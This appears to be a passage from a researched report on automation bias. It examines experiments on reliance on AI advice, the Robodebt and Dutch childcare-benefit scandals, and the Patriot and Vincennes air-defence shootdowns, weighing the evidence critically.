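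In each round, the participant gave an answer, then received a recommendation and could keep the answer or switch. The adviser was presented as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Participants were told that it had either had "extensive testing and training" for the task or was still undergoing it. The recommendation was either right or wrong. These three variables produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers had written all the recommendations beforehand, including those attributed to the AI.

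Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched in 23% of all the rounds with an adviser. They were more likely to switch when the message described the adviser as well tested. Among well-tested advisers, people followed the human most readily, but among those still in training they preferred the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even a half-trained algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst.

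### The curve from aversion to calibration

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They thought that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as it deserves. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject become overconfident. To test the idea, they scored each participant's background in AI on familiarity with the subject, experience with programming and AI products, and answers to two quiz questions.

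Switching followed the predicted curve. With other factors held constant, the chance that someone switched after advice from the AI was 20% at the lowest score, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the highest. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, and then fell to 22%.

This is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The best-informed people switched less often (16%) than the least-informed (20%), so if the 20% rate is a sign of aversion, the 16% rate should be one too. The switching rate also combines people who dropped a wrong answer for a right one with people who dropped a right answer for a wrong one, and only the second group over-trusted the adviser.

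A further analysis by Horowitz and Kahn is more relevant because it separates switches to the right answer from switches to the wrong one. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This looks like calibration, but few people had much background in AI. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 got both quiz questions fully right.

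Most participants could hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser with extensive testing and training. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, and those who got every one right switched 18% of the time. Some of the switching that Horowitz and Kahn measured probably came from people who had little confidence in their first answer and so no reason to keep it.

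These rates are lower than the 80% of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants accepted, and two differences between the experiments explain much of the gap. The aircraft figures include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no different answer to switch to. The aircraft participants also had to commit to an answer before they heard any advice, a step that Buçinca and colleagues had found reduces reliance on wrong advice. People with a chatbot can ask it before they have formed a view, and most do in ordinary use.

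### The cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians, in 6.5% of rounds against 11.6%. They were also more influenced by how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5% of rounds after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from a less-tested one. The civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

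The paper's summary tables give much higher averages, 0.14 for the cadets and 0.23 for the civilians, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The tables cover about eight-ninths of all rounds, as they would if they included every round with an adviser. The lower figures are about half as large in both groups. One guess is that they include only some of the switches, such as those in the easier rounds. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched roughly 40% less often than the civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than any estimate of how often cadets change their minds.

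Kahn and colleagues measured actual errors by counting how often people gave up a right answer because the AI recommended a wrong one. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, civilians made this error 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

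Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI equally often, in about 45% of rounds. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from over-trust did not reduce their algorithm aversion. The 45% figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they list 1,592 rounds for the civilians and 516 for the cadets. Those numbers are close to the totals for all easier rounds with an AI adviser, which would be 1,560 and 524, given that each person had five easier rounds and an AI adviser in about four-ninths of them. If the count included all of these rounds, Kahn and colleagues recorded participants as rejecting correct advice even when the AI agreed with their correct answer and they kept it.

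### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think that the cadets' education probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and working with machines. The cadets scored 0.41 on a scale of AI background, against 0.25 for the civilians. They were more excited about AI than the civilians but also more cautious. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

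But the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the civilians, who were close to guessing. Someone who has clearly seen the shape of the tail has good reason to ignore wrong advice, whatever they know about AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. But five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have accounted for only part of the difference in skill.

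The same analysis gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI made the difference. Once Kahn and colleagues controlled for whether a person was at West Point, neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice, though the analysis looked for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Being at West Point did predict who would follow wrong advice, but the cadets differed from the civilians in much more than their classes on AI. The academy selects its students and prepares them for a career in which they expect to use such systems. The cadets were also all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, in return for a tiny bonus in their course marks. For a fair test, the academy could teach half of an intake about AI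 before the experiment and the other half afterwards.

The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots had become part of everyday life by the second. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Gillespie and colleagues' finding that two in three people were using AI regularly by the winter of 2024–25. Civilians tested in 2025 might have trusted the AI more than civilians tested in 2022, or they might have learned from a few fabricated answers to trust it less. Kahn and colleagues concede that the gap explains some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI.

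The cadets' attention to testing is the most encouraging result, because officers should rely more on a system that has performed well in tests. In this experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was just as likely to be wrong as the other one, so believing the description did not help the cadets. A testing record is usually more informative in real service, but officers would often have to get it from the manufacturer or the office that bought the system, and they can rarely check it.

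The design also doesn't test errors of omission. Participants never had to notice an aircraft that the adviser had missed, and the cadets might be no better than anyone else at that. Nobody's life was at stake either. Half of the cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Danger might make officers check more carefully, or fear and haste might make them check less. An earlier experiment by Holbrook and colleagues (2024), with simulated drone strikes, is less reassuring than the West Point results, because people over-trusted an AI's advice even on whether to kill. Those deaths were imaginary too, so neither experiment can establish how an officer would act in combat.

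## Benefit agencies that treated a computer's output as proof

In the experiments with puzzles and aircraft, accepting a wrong answer cost people a small bonus at most. When a benefit agency accepts one, someone outside the agency has to pay. Australia's welfare department wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people this way between 2015 and 2019, and in the same years the Dutch tax office was pushing thousands of families into debt over childcare benefit. The Australian system did simple arithmetic, while the Dutch one included a statistical classifier that learned from past cases.

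### How Robodebt worked out a debt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on those earnings. Employers tell the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) what they paid each worker over a whole year. Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery programme that combined the two kinds of record. The programme began as a pilot in early 2015 and went through several versions and names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, which now pays these benefits.

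A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* quotes the commission's description of the process. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), and a computer compared it with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, the person had to explain why online. If the difference remained unexplained, the department spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated the debt from that average.

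Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and receives benefits for the other 13 with no income. The year's earnings are A$26,000. Divided by 26, that makes A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. To turn this into a debt, suppose that the full benefit is A$500 and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real means test was more complicated.)

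| | Fortnights in work | Fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | nil |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | nil | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | nil | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid this person by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850, even though the person had declared everything truthfully and owed nothing.

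A yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so averaging it is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight of the year. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data on benefit recipients for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many were on benefits for only part of the year, like the person in the example. Three-quarters of the people affected received Newstart, for the unemployed, or Youth Allowance, for young people, and between 20% and 40% of recipients of these benefits had earnings at the same time, as Whiteford wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

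### Who had to prove what

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. If they didn't match, a compliance officer had reason to look at the file, and officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Under Robodebt, a mismatch counted as proof unless the recipient disproved it. The tax data became the "primary source" on a person's earnings, and the department could raise a debt from it "although unconfirmed by the employer or the recipient", in the Commission's words, quoted in Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*.

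This also shifted the work of checking a debt onto recipients. The arithmetic takes a minute to redo, but checking whether the average matches a person's actual fortnightly income requires payslips, which recipients had to find themselves. The automated process covered payments made to almost 900,000 people from 2010 to 2013, so a former student might have to prove in 2016 what a café had paid her in the winter of 2011. If the café had closed, or she had moved and never saw the letter, the department kept using the average. It then sent debt collectors after some people and took money from others' tax refunds. Officials twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who later led a class action against the government, for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

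The agency made an error of commission when it treated the average as a person's real income. It applied the same rule to every file, so it repeated the error wherever earnings were uneven. The new process had also removed the compliance officer who might have noticed that a person had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half.

### The warnings

Officials had reason to doubt the scheme before it started. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, voiced concern that nobody had tested the proposal (Macdonald 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Other public servants told the Commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

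The legal warnings began in 2014. A Human Services minute that June set out the scheme's main features and named no legal obstacle. In October the department described the idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Social Services sought legal advice and was told in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. This advice should have stopped the scheme, but the Commission found no evidence that Human Services received it at the time, and Human Services went on to build the scheme.

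That excuse weakened over time. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the Commission that he had raised concerns in 2017. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reported that the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the department's legal advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get". Recipients who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the lower tier of the appeals tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued.

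The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important lower-tier decisions on social security, and that the agency build a system for passing significant ones to senior officials. These proposals suggest how the department could repeatedly lose appeals without changing its practices. A ruling helped the person who had appealed, but others who received debt notices had no easy way to learn of it. The Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the office that oversees government lawyers also failed to hinder the scheme effectively, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

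### How it ended

The department stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court found such a debt unlawful. According to the Ombudsman's report (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2021), the government announced on 29 May 2020 that it would refund repayments of debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the agency later reduced outstanding debts of this kind to zero. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in June 2020 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024).

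By then, according to Jones in *Fearful and forceless*, the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. The class action covered 648,000 people, presumably because it used a wider definition of who was affected. Money is a poor measure of the damage. The Commission heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

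### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. It pays in advance, before checking the application, and claims back any overpayment, sometimes long afterwards. Toeslagen, the branch of the tax office that runs these benefits, had good reason to catch errors early, since this would spare parents large repayments. From 2011 it also came under growing political pressure to find fraud, especially after a criminal gang brought people over from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names.

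*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the fullest account of the software. Toeslagen began using a "risk classification model" in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it learned which features went with the incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. The training produced a scorecard with a value for each indicator, and every month the model scored each new or changed application between 0 and 1.

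The applications with the highest scores went to a caseworker. One employee told the authority that these were the top hundred, while Toeslagen wrote that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below it. The software didn't reject anyone, but the agency could hold back the payment while the caseworker reviewed the file, and it usually asked the parents for documents.

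One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the risk score, though the director of Toeslagen said it could never produce a high score on its own. The tax office told the authority that the model had used this indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm its use only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the earlier training. The indicator was dropped in October 2018 because training showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because it was discriminatory. In a later letter published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's publications site, the government acknowledged that nationality had also entered the model through the age of a person's citizen service number, presumably because an adult who recently immigrated has a newer number than one born in the country.

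The tax office stated in writing that caseworkers did not know why the system had selected a case. In July 2017 it told the data protection authority that nationality played no part in choosing whom to check, but in April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that this statement had not been entirely correct or complete.

Toeslagen stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law, according to another letter on Officiële bekendmakingen.

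### What the investigators found

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that Toeslagen had broken the law by keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, by using nationality in the risk model, and by using it to look for organised fraud. It also found the last two discriminatory. The search for organised fraud did not depend on the model. In two cases, staff who had received a tip about fraud requested the details of every applicant with a particular nationality.

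A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It found that Toeslagen had applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. It blamed ministers, the tax office, the parliament that had passed a harsh law, and the administrative courts that had upheld the agency's reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

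About 69,000 people have asked for compensation and the state has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The state compensates parents from whom it wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit, however their case began, so the figure doesn't measure the algorithm's effect, even though these parents are often described as its victims. A study published by the upper house of parliament, the Eerste Kamer (2024), still treated compensation for the use of the model itself as an open question. The model influenced which parents caseworkers checked, and the all-or-nothing rule then caused much of the harm.

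### What the hidden reasons added

Robodebt's rule was simple enough that anyone with a year of payslips and a calculator could refute it, and tribunal members did. The scheme still lasted more than four years because the people in charge did not ask for this check or did not act on it. The failure was therefore institutional rather than a result of the rule's complexity.

A Dutch caseworker was in a harder position because she could check the application but not whether the system had flagged it for a good reason. Suppose a file had a high score partly because the nursery was 60 km from the family's home. If she had known that, one phone call might have told her that the mother worked next door to the nursery. Knowing only that the system had selected the file, she had to look for anything that might be wrong, and under such a strict rule a missing receipt could be enough. This account of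 how caseworkers reasoned is an inference. Testing it would require giving them the same applications with and without a flag and comparing their decisions.

If caseworkers found more faults in flagged files only because they searched harder, those findings could also have reinforced the model's errors. Toeslagen kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications to improve the model. Any examples that came from flagged files would have strengthened the model's association between faults and the kinds of families it already flagged.

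Showing caseworkers the reasons might not have made them much better at catching the model's mistakes, since Romeo and Conti found that explanations mostly don't help with this in experiments. But many ordinary employees would have seen the nationality indicator, and any of them might have objected to it years before a regulator found it.

### Whether the computer was only a cover

Some would say that none of this was over-trust. They would argue that officials wanted to save money or look tough on fraud, and that the computer's output gave them a respectable reason to do what they would have done anyway.

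In the preface to her report on Australia's robodebt scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls income averaging "patently unreliable" and describes how far public servants went to please ministers who were looking for savings. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. According to The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along*, she wrote that elements of misfeasance in public office, or the deliberate misuse of official power, "appear to exist". In a passage of the report copied by the blog North Coast Voices, Stuart Robert, one of the ministers responsible, said it had been his "strong personal view" that averaging led to incorrect debts, yet he was prepared to argue for it, so he can't have put too much trust in the output.

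Others have been more inclined to see incompetence. When Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He remarked that one should usually prefer "a stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). But this was two years before the Commission reported its findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six officials whom Holmes had referred to it, but later investigated them and published a 445-page report in 2026. Independent Australia's column *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* complains that the scenarios reported from it "all but exonerated" Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began, and Kathryn Campbell, who then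 ran Human Services.

The Dutch evidence is also mixed. An official advisory committee concluded that Toeslagen had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them, which suggests policy rather than misplaced faith in software. But that doesn't mean every caseworker who opened a flagged file wanted to harm the family in it.

One way to tell over-trust from using the machine as cover is to look at what people do when they learn that it is wrong. The master of the Royal Majesty believed the display until he saw Nantucket on the radar, and then he tried to turn the ship. Senior Australian officials had comparable evidence from the legal advice and the tribunal rulings, but the scheme carried on. The objection therefore holds for those who knew the debts were wrong and continued, because they weren't relying on the computer's output to find out what anybody owed.

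The objection doesn't hold for everyone involved, though. An official can use a computer as cover only if the person they are talking to, such as a journalist or a frightened student, assumes that it calculates debts correctly. Many recipients probably paid because they assumed this, and some junior staff probably defended debts they had never recalculated. In a scheme like this, their over-trust lets senior officials avoid giving reasons. Training staff to question a computer does little about a manager who already knows it is wrong, which is why Robodebt's opponents needed a court.

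### Compensation and reform by late 2026

The first Australian settlement gave victims little new money. The government was paying only A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, although newspapers valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The victims' lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered more evidence, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved an additional A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, more than all the unlawful debts it raised.

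Dutch parents have received much larger sums, but slowly. According to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), all recognised victims had completed their full assessment by February 2026 and get at least €30,000, though about 7,400 parents were disputing the result. The average payment by March was over €40,000. Some 19,000 parents had asked for more, for losses such as a home or a job, and 3,300 of them had received it.

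In September the responsible minister warned that the government might miss its end-of-2027 target. The foundation that most parents choose to handle these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that a bill sent to parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines.

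On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one victim, according to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* on the partisan news site De Dagelijkse Standaard. The tax office had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother, only part of it rightly. From 2017 it took so much of her wages that she kept €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. The court called the family an exceptional case, so other victims' children can't assume they will win.

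Neither country has finished changing its rules. The Dutch state's lawyers have advised that automated risk selection may count as automated decision-making under European data protection law, which would require a specific legal basis, according to a document on Officiële bekendmakingen. In Australia the Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, published algorithms and a body to audit them. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. It finished consulting the public on a framework in January 2025 but by November 2026 had set no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. In September the member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a computer had made a decision and to explain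 it. The bill was still before the House.

The same article reports a warning by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, that the government risks repeating Robodebt. Its example is the software that sets how much home care an elderly person receives. The software often underestimates what people need, and the assessors who meet them are not allowed to correct the result.

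## Air defence crews who trusted or distrusted the system wrongly

In March 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether the object on their radar was a missile aimed at them, whereas a Dutch caseworker who doubted a flagged file had time to ask the parents for documents. The crew fired and killed two British airmen. In 1988, the crew of an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner even though their own system held data that should have stopped them. Both systems applied rules that engineers had written, and neither was AI in the modern sense.

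### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's radar follows objects in the air, and its launchers fire missiles to intercept them. The computer gives each object, or "track", an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a radio query called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer the query automatically, but if the transponder is broken, the computer gets no reply, just as it would from an enemy. The computer also compares how the object is flying with stored descriptions of hostile missiles.

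*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the crew's role in firing the system. The crew must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it, and the crew has few chances to influence the earlier steps. Engineers took the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely.

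The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. Then, in the 1991 Gulf War, they had to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after that war. By 2002 its manual made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

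### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings on how a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

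The computer had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were too loose. Patriot's programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet starting its descent also matched them. The board thought the rules should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, most likely through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the airmen did not know that they looked like an enemy.

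The crew made an error of commission, but it is hard to say what they should have done instead. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. Their only other check was to wait. The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed, but if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

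Their training had not prepared them to doubt the symbol either. The Army taught Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the Ministry of Defence's words, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor told crews about it in training, so they could not have acted on the test results even if they had been as attentive to testing as the West Point cadets.

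*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Officials blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Its list is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will continue to fail, and the other factors help determine whether anyone dies when one does.

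### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders trusted the system less. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says they apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

About ten days later, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into a false missile track, or "ghost track". The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the strike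 killed the pilot.

According to Hawley, the tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch, which Hawley thought was unfair and based on hindsight. The director over-trusted the system by believing the ghost track was real, but his more immediate mistake was not realising that his order would let the batteries fire, so requiring his approval gave no protection.

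### Right about almost every flight, wrong in two shots out of eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

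Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, which sounds extremely accurate. But a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often the target is really an enemy. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all. Two of them brought down friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. (Ding counts 12 engagements and three mistakes because he includes an American F-16 that Patriot's radar locked on to. Its pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, and nobody was hurt.)

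The two figures are so far apart because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about 1% of its engagements would have been wrong, and a crew that stopped to question each one might have let real missiles through. Crews would have had far more reason to trust the same faulty software in that war. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that largely automatic operation, by crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

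Even a record of nine correct warnings out of 11 probably overstates their reliability, because it leaves out false alarms on which nobody fired. According to Ding, pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

The board also criticised the IFF equipment, which had performed badly in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defence systems, and more control for the crews.

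### Whether better crews would have held fire

Hawley puts much of the blame on training. After 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less, mostly in rote drills. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. But he doubts that any training would make people reliable at this job, which a general who asked for his help after the shootdowns described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had set out the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that it "predicted everything that happened".

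Ding thinks that even experienced operators could have done little, because they lacked the time and information to overrule the computer. He blames the way the Army buys software. The Army settles the requirements at the start and lets soldiers try the system only when it is nearly finished, by which time changing the design is too expensive.

The Tornado case supports Ding, because skill could not have replaced the missing communications equipment. The F/A-18 case better supports Hawley, because a director who had practised with launchers on standby would probably have known what "ready" did in automatic mode. However, commanders had introduced the standby arrangement only days before.

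### What the Vincennes displayed

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes later they decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

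The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, had supplied accurate data, including the aircraft's altitude, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the first public account, given by Admiral William Crowe, with the findings of the official investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Crowe said the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and was outside the usual air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, at 10,000 feet, and was inside the corridor.

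Accounts differ on whether Aegis also identified the aircraft as an airliner. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that it identified a civilian aircraft, citing a 2018 magazine article rather than the investigation. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim and present the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification.

The ship's consoles most probably showed only a climbing aircraft with a code that fitted an airliner but did not prove it was one. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, every console showed the aircraft sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. None showed Mode II, a military code, although the crew remembered one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give friend, unknown and hostile as examples of identities in Aegis, and none of these means "airliner".

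If Aegis had labelled the aircraft an airliner and the crew had ignored the label, they would have distrusted the system wrongly. If they misread an altitude, they may not have distrusted it at all. Ding gives several possible reasons for the misreading:

- The display gave the altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, in the middle of a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued with his boss for an indicator of the rate of change and lost.
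- Someone may have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was shrinking as it approached, for its altitude.
- Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one, 4474, for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received correct data on the wrong aircraft. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway proposed this explanation after reconstructing the events.

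If Dotterway is right, the crew relied on the system too much at that moment, because they assumed that a number still referred to the same aircraft.

The Navy's investigators favoured a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit what they see to the attack they expect. Later studies put more weight on confusing displays and too much information. Both could be true, since someone who expects a dive and has to work out the altitude trend under fire can easily mistake a climb for a descent. The best evidence of real distrust is second-hand. According to a *Newsweek* investigation that Ding cites, the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers, and a colleague said the officer used his screen to hold sticky notes.

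### The Army's way and the Navy's way

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems to show how an organisation can teach its people to trust a machine too much or too little. The two systems do similar jobs and can both fire without human action, but the Army ran Patriot differently from how the Navy ran Aegis.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Automatic engagement as the default | Several sailors help to identify each track, even in an automatic mode |
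| Emphasis in training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Equipment can fail, and the crew is responsible |
| Disaster | Two friendly aircraft in 2003, three dead | An airliner in 1988, 290 dead |

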